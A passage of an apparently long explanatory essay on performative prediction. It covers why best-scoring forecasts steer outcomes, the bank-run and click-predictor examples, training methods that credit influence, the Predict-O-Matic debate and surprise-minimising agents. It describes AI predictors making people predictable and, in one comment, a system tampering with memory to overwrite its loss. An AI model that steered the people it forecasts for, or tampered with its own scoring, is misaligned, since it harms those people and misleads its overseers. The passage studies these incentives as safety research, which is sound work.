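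A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that checking whether the model is optimal is harder, because the developer has to know how every other model would have performed on the data that model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing we hear challenges what we believe. Perdomo adds that if a predictor's forecasts match the outcomes they cause, someone who looks only at the data may conclude that the predictor has no influence on outcomes and is just very good at forecasting them.

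### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

In the coin example, the optimal forecast was wrong by ten points. Oesterheld and colleagues examine whether this error was specific to the example or the scoring rule. They consider a forecaster who announces a probability p, knowing that the event will then have probability f(p). A fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p.

Let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast of p. For the usual scoring rules it is lowest at 50%, where entropy is highest. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected score under any smooth proper rule is G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). Putting f(p) in place of q and differentiating gives the effect of a small change in the forecast:

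change in expected score = G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p)

The first term rewards the forecaster for moving the forecast towards the truth, and the second for moving the truth towards an outcome that is easier to predict. At a fixed point the first term is zero, but the second usually isn't. A tiny exaggeration there barely reduces accuracy, because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, while the gain from steering the outcome grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration.

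A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be the best forecast only if f′(p) is zero, meaning the forecast has no effect at that point, or G′(p) is zero, meaning G is flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if we draw f at random from a sufficiently smooth family of functions, the chance that either condition holds at such a fixed point is zero. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are an exception, since the forecaster can't make them more extreme.

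Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster can score better by being dishonest even when only one accurate forecast exists. Their proof starts with a world in which every forecast comes true exactly, so the forecaster would prefer some confident forecasts to a less certain one. It then weakens the forecast's influence very slightly, so that only one accurate forecast, or fixed point, remains.

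For example, suppose a forecast of p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.9p + 0.05. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 100% makes the true probability 95%, and its expected squared error is 0.05. Every other forecast has a lower expected squared error than the accurate one. Perdomo proves in a more general setting that a predictor can pass every calibration check and still have the highest performative risk of any predictor, while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

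#### The size of the error

Setting the change in expected score to zero also shows how inaccurate the best forecast can be:

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| ÷ G″(p)

For the quadratic score, the product of the last two factors is |p − 1/2|, so the error is at most half the slope of f. In the coin example, the optimal forecast was 90% and the slope was 0.25, which gives a limit of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, exactly the forecast's error of ten percentage points. For log loss, the same product never exceeds about 0.22, so the limit is less than half as large. But small errors can still matter near 0 and 1, where a forecast that is off by only a point or two may misstate the probability of the unlikely outcome by a large multiple.

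The formula applies to self-defeating forecasts as well as self-fulfilling ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate, so that schools can help them. Suppose a student has a 40% risk of dropping out without extra help, and each percentage point of forecast risk leads to enough help to lower the true risk by half a point. The accurate forecast is 26.7%. The forecast with the best expected quadratic score is 32.5%, which lowers the true risk to 23.75%. This forecast gives the school an overestimate of the risk, but the student is better off, so steering need not harm the people it affects.

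When forecasts strongly influence outcomes, a nearly accurate forecast can still make an event far less likely than another forecast would have. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the only fixed point is 80%, but a forecast of zero makes the true probability 2.4%. The forecast of zero has the lower expected squared error, 0.024 against 0.16 for the fixed point. A test of accuracy alone would detect its 2.4-point error but not that it had made a likely event very unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that when the slope of f can be arbitrarily close to 1, the best forecast can differ from the only fixed point by almost 100 percentage points.

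### Changing the scoring rule

If the size of the error depends on G′(p) ÷ G″(p), a designer could look for a scoring rule that makes this ratio small. Such rules exist when there are two outcomes. For example, if an accurate forecast of p scores e^(Kp) on average, for some large number K, then the ratio is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most the slope of f divided by K.

Such a rule penalizes some errors far more heavily than others. Suppose the slope is at most 0.5 and the designer wants an error of at most one percentage point. K must then be 50, and the penalty for a small misreport is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is a half. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a model trained with a rule like this may predict much worse near a half. Paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another would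 also be absurd. They prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

The exponential rule doesn't remove the incentive to steer the outcome either. It keeps the forecast close to the truth, but the forecaster still gains by making the event more likely, because e^(Kp) rises with p.

With three or more outcomes, even near-accuracy can't be guaranteed. Each forecast over three outcomes can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with G as the height of a curved surface above it. Contour lines join forecasts that would earn the same score if accurate. With only two outcomes, a forecaster can misreport only up or down the slope, and a designer can make the surface curve sharply enough to deter this. With three, the forecaster can also misreport along a contour.

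Suppose people respond to a sideways misreport in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill. The misreport lowers the forecaster's score by an amount that depends on how much the slope of the surface turns between the truth and the report. Whatever rule the designer chooses, some contour has to enclose a circle of fixed size in the middle of the triangle, so part of that contour bends only gently. Along that part the slope hardly turns, so the forecaster gains more from the uphill move than it loses by misreporting.

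Oesterheld and colleagues use this construction to prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given maximum slope. But the proof guarantees only a small error, about 0.013 times the maximum slope when influence is weak, so it does not show that the best available rule would perform badly.

#### Five outcomes in simulation

To see how large the errors are with the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random response functions for forecasts over five outcomes. For each outcome, they randomly drew the distribution that would follow if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. Any other forecast produced a mixture of these five distributions, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They then searched for the forecast with the best expected score for each function. They abandoned 52 searches that took longer than two minutes,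 leaving 948.

The mean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.100, about the error made by shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another in an otherwise accurate forecast. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the cases exceeded 0.138. The best-scoring forecasts were further from the fixed points, at a mean distance of 0.152, than from the probabilities they produced.

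Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence on the outcome, but the correlation was only about 0.31. Errors correlated more strongly, at 0.41, with the fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes. This fits the theory, since the surface is flat in the middle and steeper towards the edges. These results show that substantial errors do not depend on specially constructed examples. However, we can infer little from them about the errors of real forecasters, because the response functions were not chosen to resemble how people react to a forecast.

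### A forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability p, the true probability of a run is:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of the quadratic score in which higher scores are better. With two outcomes, it equals 1 minus twice the squared error, so the highest possible score is 1.

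| Forecast of a run | True probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Announcing that a run is certain earns a higher expected score than any other possible forecast, including those not in the table. The announcement is wrong by 5.4 points, but it frightens so many readers that the outcome becomes easier to predict than under any accurate forecast. A forecaster who maximises the expected score will therefore choose it even without wanting a run. If f had made the calm outcome slightly more predictable than the panic, the same scoring rule would have favoured a reassuring forecast.

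Now suppose the newspaper instead retrains its AI repeatedly on what happened after the AI's earlier forecasts for many similar banks. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, each round of retraining replaces the forecast p with f(p), the rate of runs that p produced. The forecast ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above 60%. A forecast that starts at 61% reaches 67% after ten rounds and 86% after twenty. A forecast that starts at exactly 60% stays there, but even a tiny disturbance sends it towards 10% or 90%.

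This happens because of the slope of f at each fixed point. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so each round shrinks a small error. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so each round enlarges a small error.

Both procedures can cause a wave of bank runs. The score maximiser causes them because they improve its score. The retrained predictor has no such incentive, since it would score 0.82 at either 10% or 90%, and retraining never compares the two. It drifts to 90% because each forecast makes runs more common and the next forecast reflects the increase. Showing that a predictor helped cause what it predicted is therefore not enough to show that it had an incentive to do so, and removing the incentive would not by itself protect the bank.

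According to Palacio-Vera, bank runs allow several accurate forecasts because people who expect a run want to withdraw their money too, so they do what they expect others to do. If nearly everyone behaves this way and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be right even where no correct private forecast was possible. Drivers who avoid the roads they expect others to use do the opposite, and in that case the outcome tends to settle at a single point.

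Oesterheld and colleagues find the same division when they measure performance over many rounds by regret, the gap between a learner's total score and that of a well-informed rival. If the rival is scored on the outcomes that the learner's forecasts produced, then under mild conditions regret per round falls to zero exactly when the learner's average inaccuracy does. But if the rival is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have produced, the learner has to approach the performatively optimal forecast to bring regret per round to zero, which can mean steering the outcome.

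### What the forecaster has to know

The theorems on score maximisers assume a very capable forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that the forecaster knows f, although the person who chose the scoring rule does not, and that it picks the forecast with the best expected score given f. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the theorems show that an incentive to steer is present, but not that training reveals it.

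Steering outcomes generally takes more knowledge than forecasting them accurately. A retrained predictor can reach a fixed point without modeling its influence on people. To find the optimal forecast, it needs information about what would happen after forecasts it has never made. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this can mean exploring the entire distribution map, even if the map is very smooth. A learner that improves its performative risk in small steps is guaranteed to find the optimum only if that risk is shaped like a bowl, and Perdomo and colleagues show that it can be shaped like a dome even when the ordinary loss is a bowl. In the example with f(p) = 0.9p + 0.05, the performative risk is dome-shaped and peaks at the only accurate forecast.

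This protects somewhat against steering by a weak predictor that sees only the results of its own similar forecasts. It protects much less if the predictor already knows a lot about how people react to news of a possible bank run, because the predictor may be able to work out f without experimenting.

The basic framework also assumes that people respond to a model the same way each time someone deploys it, regardless of what happened before. But people who have seen three false alarms will probably pay less attention to the next alarm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the response changes over time, or in which people lose trust in a predictor after it makes mistakes. Other researchers have studied several predictors that influence the same population, and generative models that learn from data containing their own earlier output. Retraining these generative models converges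 if their own output makes up a small enough share of the data.

Most of these extensions give conditions under which retraining settles at a stable point. Allowing the response to develop over time also gives the forecaster a new way to steer what it later observes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the problem then comes closer to standard reinforcement learning, where an action can change the situations that the learner meets later. A forecast that scores badly today could offset that loss by making people easier to predict tomorrow, provided that training credits today's forecast with tomorrow's score.

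## When training gives a predictor credit for its influence

The newspaper's AI would predict a bank run with certainty only if it chose forecasts by their expected score, taking into account how each forecast would affect the outcome. Engineers seldom build predictors that way. They adjust a predictor's parameters a little after each batch of outcomes, following a gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as the parameters change. Whether this training gives the predictor credit for its influence depends largely on which effects of a forecast are included in the gradient.

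### The two parts of the gradient

Let S(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p when the true probability is q. A forecast that influences the outcome affects its score both directly, as p, and through q = f(p). The chain rule separates the two effects:

full gradient = (effect of changing p, with q fixed) + f′(p) × (effect of changing q, with p fixed)

For a smooth proper scoring rule, these are the two terms that decided which forecast scores best:

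accuracy term = G″(p)(f(p) − p)

influence term = f′(p)G′(p)

Ordinary supervised training computes only the accuracy term. The predictor issues p, and the engineers record whether the bank then suffers a run (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The software calculates how the score would have changed if p had been slightly different, holding y constant because it has no formula for how p affected y. Averaged over many outcomes, the result is the effect of changing p with q fixed at f(p).

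Oesterheld and colleagues write this training objective as S(p, ⊥f(p)), where ⊥ is a stop-gradient, which keeps the value of f(p) but sets its derivative to zero. Programmers can insert a stop-gradient deliberately, but supervised training has one by default because the outcome is supplied as a plain number.

The bank-run example shows how much this omits. With the same quadratic score as before, G′(p) is 4p − 2 and G″(p) is 4:

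| Forecast of a run | Accuracy term | Influence term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 55% | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| 90% | 0 | +1.02 | +1.02 |

If the forecast starts at 55%, supervised training lowers it to 10%, while a method that followed the full gradient would raise it to 100%. Supervised training also stops changing the forecast at 90%, although a more alarming forecast would score better.

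Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for the usual rules, the accuracy term is zero only at a fixed point. They also prove that small gradient steps converge to a fixed point if they start close enough to it and the forecast's influence there is weak enough. With two outcomes, the influence is weak enough if the slope of f at the fixed point is between −1 and 1, which is true of the fixed points at 10% and 90% but not the one at 60%. The convergence proof assumes that each step uses the true probability f(p). For training on individual outcomes, they rely on a similar theorem by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues.

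### Which training methods give credit

A forecast can influence the outcome it is about, and it can also influence outcomes that the predictor will face later. Training methods differ on both:

| Training method | Credit for influencing the current outcome | Credit for influencing later outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on a fixed archive | No | No |
| Supervised, on outcomes the predictor affected | No | Not directly |
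| Reinforcement learning on each forecast's own score | Yes | Not directly |
| Reinforcement learning on the total score over time | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing among models by their accuracy in use | Yes | Yes |

#### A fixed archive

When a model trains on an archive, the outcomes were recorded before it made its forecasts, so f is constant and its slope is zero. The archive may record the habits of readers whom an earlier predictor influenced, and the new model will learn those habits. But its outputs during training can't change the outcomes it is scored against. If the company later deploys the model, collects fresh data and retrains, the forecasts can still drift to a fixed point, as the bank forecasts did, even though training gives the model no credit for its influence.

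#### Outcomes the predictor affected

When a predictor learns continually from people who see its forecasts, the stop-gradient removes credit for influencing the current outcome. It is less clear whether it also removes credit for influencing later outcomes. Suppose a click predictor could make a slightly worse forecast today, raising its loss by 0.1 bits, and this led the app to show stories that made the reader easier to predict tomorrow, lowering its loss by 0.5 bits. Its total loss over the two days would be 0.4 bits lower.

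Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, argues that supervised training would not generally teach a predictor to make a worse forecast today so that its reader is more predictable tomorrow. Today's update pushes against the worse forecast. Tomorrow's update strengthens the parameters that produced tomorrow's good forecast, which need not be the ones that made the reader predictable. If the same parameters do both, tomorrow's update may strengthen the manipulation by accident. Demski expects this to be fragile, because other parameters that forecast equally well tomorrow would also be strengthened, without having been penalised today. He calls the argument "very rough intuitions" and asks whether anyone can formalise it. I find it persuasive as an account of what the gradient rewards, but it does not rule out training strengthening manipulation by accident.

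Researchers call training myopic if it rewards each output only for its immediate score. Demski points out in a later post, *Defining Myopia*, that myopia alone does not prevent steering. A perfectly myopic score maximiser would still announce that a bank run is certain, because the announcement earns its high score on the same question it answers. The stop-gradient, rather than myopia, keeps supervised training from rewarding that announcement.

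*Open Problems with Myopia* also distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. A system could give short-sighted answers throughout training and still have longer-term aims. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai worries that a system that came to aim for a low recorded loss might, if capable enough, tamper with the computer's memory to overwrite the loss or the correct answer. Another commenter thinks this unlikely because a system would need a detailed model of its own hardware even to have such an aim, and training tends to produce simpler aims. Demski accepts that myopia does not rule out such tampering.

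#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a forecast as an action. It tries various forecasts, observes the scores and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. Suppose a developer tries forecasts of 88% and 92% on many banks like the one in the example:

| Forecast of a run | Runs that follow | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88.7% | 0.799 |
| 92% | 91.2% | 0.840 |

Supervised training would raise the lower forecast and reduce the higher one until both were 90%. Reinforcement learning would favour 92%, and further trials would lead it to 100%. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model of how readers react, because each score already reflects their reaction.

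Oesterheld and colleagues describe two standard methods that give a predictor credit for its influence. Policy gradients raise the probability of forecasts that scored well. Q-learning estimates the average score that follows each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest estimate. If the developer rewards the total score over many days, the click predictor also gets credit for a forecast that loses 0.1 bits today but saves 0.5 bits tomorrow.

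A developer can use reinforcement learning without giving a predictor credit for its influence. One method, decoupled approval, samples two actions independently, takes one, and asks a judge to rate the other. With forecasts, the developer would publish one and score the other against the outcome. The scored forecast could not have affected that outcome, so it would get no credit for influence.

#### Choosing among models

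Companies often train several models and keep the one that predicts best. Suppose two click predictors, both trained by supervised learning, serve separate groups of readers. The first group keeps clicking on half of the stories, while the second gradually comes to click on nine in ten. Both models forecast accurately, but the first has a loss of 1 bit and the second a loss of 0.47 bits. The company keeps the second model and builds its next versions from it. This choice rewards the model for changing its readers, even though no gradient did so during training.

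Such a selection process is an outer loop. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an automated search over learning algorithms that ranks them by total score during use. The search would select for algorithms that maximise S(p, f(p)) directly, even if every algorithm it started with had a stop-gradient. Population-based training, which Krueger and colleagues used in their simulations, is another outer loop. If the company instead compared its two models on an archive that neither had influenced, a model could not raise its score by changing readers.

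### Tracing the path from forecast to score

A designer can look for possible incentives before training anything, using the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects, with one node for the system's decision and at least one for its score. To test for an incentive to control a variable X, the designer imagines changing the decision in a way that can affect the score only through X. If such a change would alter the expected score under every optimal policy, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on X.

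They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score. Without the path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score, so the imagined change makes no difference. With the path, they construct a system that fits the diagram and has the incentive, but other systems that fit the same diagram may not have it.

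In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender is rewarded for clicks. Its posts affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks. The recommender may therefore gain by changing those opinions, perhaps with posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. They remove this incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This works only if the separate model has not learned the effects of earlier posts.

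For the newspaper's AI, the causal path has three steps: the forecast affects withdrawals, withdrawals can cause a bank run, and the run affects the AI's score. When the AI trains on an archive, its forecast can't affect withdrawals. That path therefore doesn't exist, and the theorem rules out an incentive to control withdrawals.

Supervised training on live outcomes is harder to classify. There is a complete causal path from the prediction through the outcome to the score, and the best-scoring policy would use it, but the gradient doesn't account for it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and warn that a change in the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it. The newspaper could reveal it just by starting to keep whichever of several models scored best with its readers. The causal diagram would look the same, so a designer has to examine the training procedure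 as well.

### Steering that training never rewarded

A predictor might also use its influence without having received credit for it in training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways predictors could come to take their own effects into account, even if nobody runs a gradient through those effects. These include outer loops, competition between companies, search, generalisation and training methods that do not use gradients.

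A predictor searches if it considers several possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score. Engineers might build this in, or a network might learn to do it because it helps with hard questions. Supervised training can teach the predictor how depositors react to alarming news, as a fact about banks. If the predictor applies that knowledge to its own candidate forecasts, 100% will have a better expected score than 10% or 90%. The stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, because it affects how training updates the parameters, not how the finished system compares forecasts.

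Generalisation is a problem even for a predictor trained only on historical data. Suppose one network has learned to report the true probability and another has learned to report whatever will score best. On historical data they make the same forecasts, because a proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best report when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Their losses are therefore identical, and more of this data cannot distinguish them. Their forecasts first differ when someone deploys them where forecasts affect outcomes.

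Hudson presents this as a possibility and does not estimate how likely it is. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own analysis, since a model may pursue a different objective on new predictions even if training gave it the right incentives. What a network learns in this situation depends on which rules are easiest for networks to learn, which has to be studied empirically because it cannot be derived from the gradient formula.

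Training without gradients could reward influence directly. A method might try random changes to a deployed predictor and keep those that reduced its loss, including any that did so by making people more predictable.

### The Predict-O-Matic debate

In 2019 several AI safety researchers debated online whether a powerful predictor would search for self-fulfilling forecasts or merely arrive at one. A predictor that searches can choose the self-fulfilling forecast with the best score, however bad the outcome is for people. Without a search, the forecast it arrives at depends on its starting point and how people react to its predictions.

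Demski set out the main positions in a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a company with a machine that predicts almost anything. An intern worries that the machine will have several self-fulfilling predictions to choose from. A mathematician replies that training only makes the machine's outputs more like what has already happened.

#### The case for search, and its retraction

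The online essay *Predictors as Agents* imagines a predictor that watches an AI lab through a camera, while the staff consult its predictions. Bob suspects that Alice is plotting against him. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Both predictions are fixed points, because each comes true if the system makes it. The essay argues that a powerful predictor would predict whichever outcome was easier to predict in detail.

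The argument's author later withdrew it. Suppose the system predicts the quarrel 70% of the time and the reconciliation 30%, and each prediction comes true. The data then contain 70% quarrels and 30% reconciliations, the same mixture the system already produces. Training therefore doesn't push the system to change the mixture, even if reconciliations are much easier to predict. The system will get better at the details of both, and the mixture may still drift towards whichever is simpler to learn.

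The gradient formula supports the retraction. In this example f(p) = p, so the accuracy term is zero at every forecast. Supervised training omits the influence term, which would push the system towards whichever outcome scored better. The original argument still applies to a predictor that searches over forecasts or learns by reinforcement.

#### A predictor without a self

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that ordinary predictors would not look for self-fulfilling forecasts. A machine-learning system processes data about itself like any other data. Its model of the world may include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, but without special code it has no reason to treat that device as itself. It also cannot use its answer as an input, because it has not produced the answer yet.

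The post compares this with a stock analyst who believes that a company is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, so the forecast would fail. The analyst then looks for a column that would still be true after people read it. John_Maxwell argues that this check is an extra step that a simple predictor lacks.

Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that training favours simple networks. A network already contains machinery for making predictions, so if it also needs to model what the Predict-O-Matic will say, the simplest solution is to reuse that machinery, which amounts to having a self-model. John_Maxwell answered that someone can expect two staplers to work the same way without believing they are the same stapler.

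Neither side offered a proof. Even if Hubinger is right, a self-model is not enough for the kind of search the intern feared, which also requires comparing fixed points by their scores. Suppose the newspaper's AI first predicts that it will forecast a 61% chance of a run. It calculates that this forecast would make the true chance 61.2%, revises its prediction, and repeats the process until it reaches 90%. It uses its self-model to find this fixed point without comparing its score with that of the fixed point at 10%.

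Lukas Finnveden argued that the answer depends on the data. He agreed that a predictor trained on a fixed archive and then frozen would probably behave as John_Maxwell described. But if engineers let a predictor forecast the future and then train it on what follows, a model that accounts for its own effects will be more accurate, and training will select it. John_Maxwell thought this sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden replied that engineers might train a model this way while believing they were doing supervised learning.

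The two-term gradient suggests that each of them is partly right. Training on live outcomes favours models that account for their own effects, because the accuracy term rewards a forecast for matching the outcome it produces. But among accurate forecasts, it does not favour those that produce more predictable outcomes.

#### Landing on a fixed point

Demski doubted that there is a sharp line between searching for a predictable outcome and landing on one. He imagined a person who often asks the Predict-O-Matic what they will do next, and then tends to do it. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns the regularities, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together they arrive at a highly predictable routine, even though the predictor isn't searching for one. If the predictor learns to anticipate this process, it may predict the final routine straight away.

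In the same comments, Vanessa Kosoy gave a small mathematical model of landing and sketched a proof. Each round, a predictor announces A or B. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. If it announces B, B always happens. The predictor wrongly assumes that A has a fixed frequency, estimates that frequency from past outcomes, and announces A or B at random in the estimated proportions.

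If the predictor announces B in a share b of the rounds, then B happens in a share b + 0.01(1 − b), which is slightly more. The estimate for B therefore keeps rising, and the predictor eventually announces B every time. If it re-estimated the share from a large batch of new data at each step, it would go from announcing B 1% of the time to more than half the time in 68 steps. The predictor ends up with the perfectly predictable outcome, as a score maximiser would, although nothing rewarded it for predictability.

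A small change to Kosoy's model shows that this agreement is a coincidence. The change replaces B with two outcomes, C and D. Announcing either one leads to C or D with equal probability, while announcing A leads to A 99% of the time and otherwise to C or D. The share of A now shrinks by 1% at each step until the predictor announces only C and D. The entropy of the outcome is about 0.09 bits after announcing A, but 1 bit after announcing C or D. The predictor drifts towards a set of announcements that lead only to outcomes within that set, whether or not those outcomes are easy to predict.

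A commenter called Bunthut described how even a predictor without a self-model might act as if it had a goal. Suppose it comes to expect that the metal box on the desk, which is in fact the computer running it, will output whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well the owner protects the records, which depends on the box's output. The predictor expects the box to output the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because people who distrust digital storage buy more paper, and therefore more paperclips. Since that probability would be self-fulfilling, the predictor gives it as the correct answer.

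The predictor does not need to know that it is the box, or to simulate itself in detail, so this avoids John_Maxwell's objection that a predictor cannot know its own answer in advance. The belief about the box is also accurate as long as the predictor holds it, so training on accuracy would not correct it. Bunthut does not explain how a predictor would form this belief, and a record of accurate, ordinary forecasts from the box would give the predictor no reason to form it.

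## Experiments in simulated worlds

According to the analysis of gradients, a learner will shape its later observations when training credits it for doing so, and ordinary supervised training gives no such credit. Researchers have tested both predictions in small simulated worlds. In some experiments, they rewarded an agent directly for predictable observations. In others, they trained a learner only to predict, gave it a way to make the world easier to predict, and checked whether the learner used it.

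### Agents rewarded for low surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was for seeing things like those they had already seen. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. At each step the reward is:

reward = log p(current state)

Here p is a model fitted to the states the agent has met so far in the same episode (one game or attempt). Unlike the active inference agents, this agent starts each episode with no fixed prior. It also observes p's current parameters, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximize total reward over the episode, so it can learn to accept a surprise now if that makes later states more probable.

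Whether a surprise-minimizing agent changes its surroundings depends on how much surprise it would experience if it did nothing. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot standing outdoors in changeable weather. Suppose the robot experiences 2 bits of surprise per step in the weather, 5 bits per step during the three unfamiliar steps it takes to build a shelter, and 0.2 bits per step inside. Building adds 9 bits more than standing in the rain over those three steps, but the shelter then saves 1.8 bits per step, so the robot makes up the difference after five steps inside. If the weather never changed, standing still would produce almost no surprise and the robot would never build.

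Berseth and colleagues chose worlds of the first sort, which they call unstable. In the game Tetris, blocks keep falling, and a neglected board fills up in new patterns. Clearing rows keeps the board low and familiar. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimising agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost games, matching an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty piled the blocks into new patterns and played worse as training went on. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise minimiser learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

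In another world, enemies chase the agent through hallways, and it can escape through doors whose positions change between episodes. Searching for the doors raises surprise at first but greatly lowers it later. The agent learned to search, but with only the surprise reward it did not explore enough to reach the safe room. It reached the room after the researchers added a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. The incentive existed from the start, so an agent that stays still may not have discovered what it would gain by moving.

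To measure how unstable a world is, Berseth and colleagues compared a novelty seeker and a surprise minimiser with an agent that acts at random. In Tetris, the novelty seeker's entropy was only 1.5 above the random agent's, while the surprise minimiser's was 11.9 below it. In the Atari game Berzerk, the novelty seeker's was 17.2 above and the surprise minimiser's only 2.9 below, so there was little surprise to remove. For this reason, they expected their surprise-minimising method to do poorly on most Atari games. Its successes come from worlds that become disordered without the agent causing it, and where playing well also keeps the world stable.

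The designer can also choose what counts as familiar. When Berseth and colleagues filled the model's memory with pictures of a checkerboard before a game of Tetris, the agent stacked its blocks to look more like one. As in active inference, the initial expectations worked as a reward function.

#### Making people predictable on purpose

In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) applied the same reward to simulated people. Their controller sets hourly electricity prices for office workers, who shift their consumption in response. It is rewarded for lowering the building's energy bill, plus a weight α times the surprise reward, which is calculated from the workers' hourly consumption. To minimise its own surprise, the controller tries to make the workers' days alike, as Arnold and colleagues openly state.

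With the surprise term's weight, α, at 0.12, consumption was steadier throughout training, and the controller reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the term. A weight of 0.01 made no visible difference, and weights of 0.25 or more gave worse results than leaving the term out. The simulated workers ended up concentrating their consumption in a tall peak just before the expensive hours, which worked well for the building but would strain the grid if many buildings did it.

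The comparison controller, which had no reward for predictability, also made consumption steadier as it trained, though later and less so. It learned a consistent pricing policy, and the workers responded consistently.

### Agents that switch between calm and novelty

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested such agents in a stable world, the case dark room critics would raise, and in an unstable one. In a static maze, the surprise minimiser learned to stand still, while an agent rewarded for surprise explored and found the exit. On a map where butterflies move at random, the surprise minimiser chased and caught them, while the surprise seeker learned to avoid them.

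The agent hunts butterflies because its model treats each square of the map as independently occupied or empty. A butterfly that wanders evenly over 100 squares occupies each one 1% of the time, which gives 0.08 bits of entropy per square and about 8 bits in all. Catching the butterfly removes those 8 bits for the rest of the episode. If the game allowed it, the agent would presumably also shut butterflies in a box, since that would reduce entropy too.

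Hugessen and colleagues then let an agent choose before each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. The agent favors the option that has moved the entropy of its observations further, up or down, from that of a random agent. This worked in the maze, where the agent chose to seek surprise, and in Tetris, where it chose to avoid it. On the large butterfly map it also chose to avoid surprise, and it caught more than half the butterflies. But when butterflies were made very common, a random agent already caught most of them by accident, so avoiding butterflies changed the entropy more, and the agent avoided them. The option that gives the agent the most control over entropy only sometimes helps with the task.

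Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, repeated the comparison on the small maps with fifteen runs per method. Even in its best twenty-episode stretch, the surprise minimiser reached the maze exit only about 1% of the time. It caught 2.71 butterflies per episode against 2.29 for random movement, a much weaker result than on the large map.

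They propose a single reward in place of the switch:

reward = information gained about how the world works − λ × unavoidable uncertainty about the next state

While the agent still has something to learn, the first term dominates and it explores. Once it has learned how a region works, only the second term remains and it prefers calm. An agent trained with a practical approximation of this reward caught 3.47 butterflies per episode and reached the exit in 79% of episodes at its peak. By the end of training, it reached the exit in only 4% of episodes because it had nothing left to learn about the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar had predicted this decline.

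Their results do not show that the new reward is necessary. An established curiosity method, which rewards the agent for visiting states where a small network still makes prediction errors, reached the exit every time at its peak and caught 3.26 butterflies. But the surprise minimiser's failure in the maze supports the two-room calculation from active inference.

### A dark room for language models

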